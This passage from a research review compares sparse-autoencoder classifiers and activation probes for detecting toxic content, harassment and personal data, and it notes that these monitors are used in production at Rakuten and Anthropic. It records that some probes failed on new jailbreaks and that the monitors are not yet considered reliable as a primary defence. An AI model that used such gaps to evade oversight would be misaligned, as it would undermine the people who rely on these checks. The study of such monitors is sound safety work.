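| Gallifant and colleagues | macro F1 | toxicity 50%, others not stated | word counts, raw probe on last token | ahead overall, about equal in the direct toxicity comparison |
| Smith and colleagues | AUROC | not stated | raw linear probe | near equal on familiar data with several features, worse on new jailbreaks |
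| Tillman and Mossing | AUROC | harassment 29%, violence 43%, others about 50% | raw probe, prompted probe, asking GPT-4o | usually above the raw probe, below the prompted probe when data are scarce |
| Goodfire | recall and F1 per item | not stated | raw and attention-based probes, fine-tuned DeBERTa, prompted models | above the other probes, equal to or below DeBERTa |
| *Qwen-Scope* | F1 | 50% | none for toxicity | above 0.90 in English |

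Pooling probably accounts for much of the SAE advantage in the studies by Gallifant and colleagues and by Tillman and Mossing, because their SAE classifiers pooled features across the whole text while their raw-activation probes used only one token. It also helps explain why Smith and colleagues saw no such advantage, if the information they needed was already at one token. Training an attention-based probe on raw activations from the same toxicity and harassment data would be a simple way to test this.

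The choice of metric explains less than one might expect, because the toxicity data are balanced and two of the other studies use AUROC. It matters most for transfer between languages. An F1 of 0.592 on Chinese texts could mean that the English features do not detect toxicity in Chinese, or that they rank the texts fairly well but the threshold learned in English is wrong for Chinese, perhaps because the sums over tokens are higher or lower. AUROC would distinguish the two, which matters because a wrong threshold is much easier to fix.

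The studies agree more about language transfer than their conclusions suggest. Gallifant and colleagues' English classifier did best on Russian (0.888) and worst on Chinese, and *Qwen-Scope* reports the same pattern, with good transfer to Russian and French and poor transfer to Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. Tillman and Mossing also found that SAE classifiers trained on English did poorly on other languages. Goodfire's success with Japanese does not contradict this, because its training data included Japanese.

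Results still conflict for other kinds of distribution shift. SAE features held up better than raw activations when Goodfire moved from synthetic to real messages, but worse when Smith and colleagues moved to new jailbreaks. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons: its shift may have been larger, its SAE had fewer features relative to the size of the model's activations, it classified tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of its data was Japanese. Goodfire's raw probes did better than its SAE classifiers on English data alone, which gives the last reason some support, although that test used synthetic messages. The two studies differ in all these respects, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

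Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, try to reconcile the conflicting results by distinguishing what SAEs are used for. They argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts people can already name, and especially good at revealing ones nobody had thought to look for. The question marks in Smith and colleagues' data fit this argument well. People can name and label toxicity, harassment and personal data, so on this view a raw probe or a fine-tuned model is the natural first choice for them. Goodfire's result is the exception and still needs an explanation.

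### Interpretability tools in production

After the study, Rakuten began using the SAE classifiers to filter personal data, which Goodfire describes as the first known use of SAEs by a business to guard a language model. Plain activation probes have also run on live traffic, for example in the first stage of Anthropic's screening for weapons-related requests.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this translation is proving tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Anthropic now runs monitors built on these tools in production, although the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
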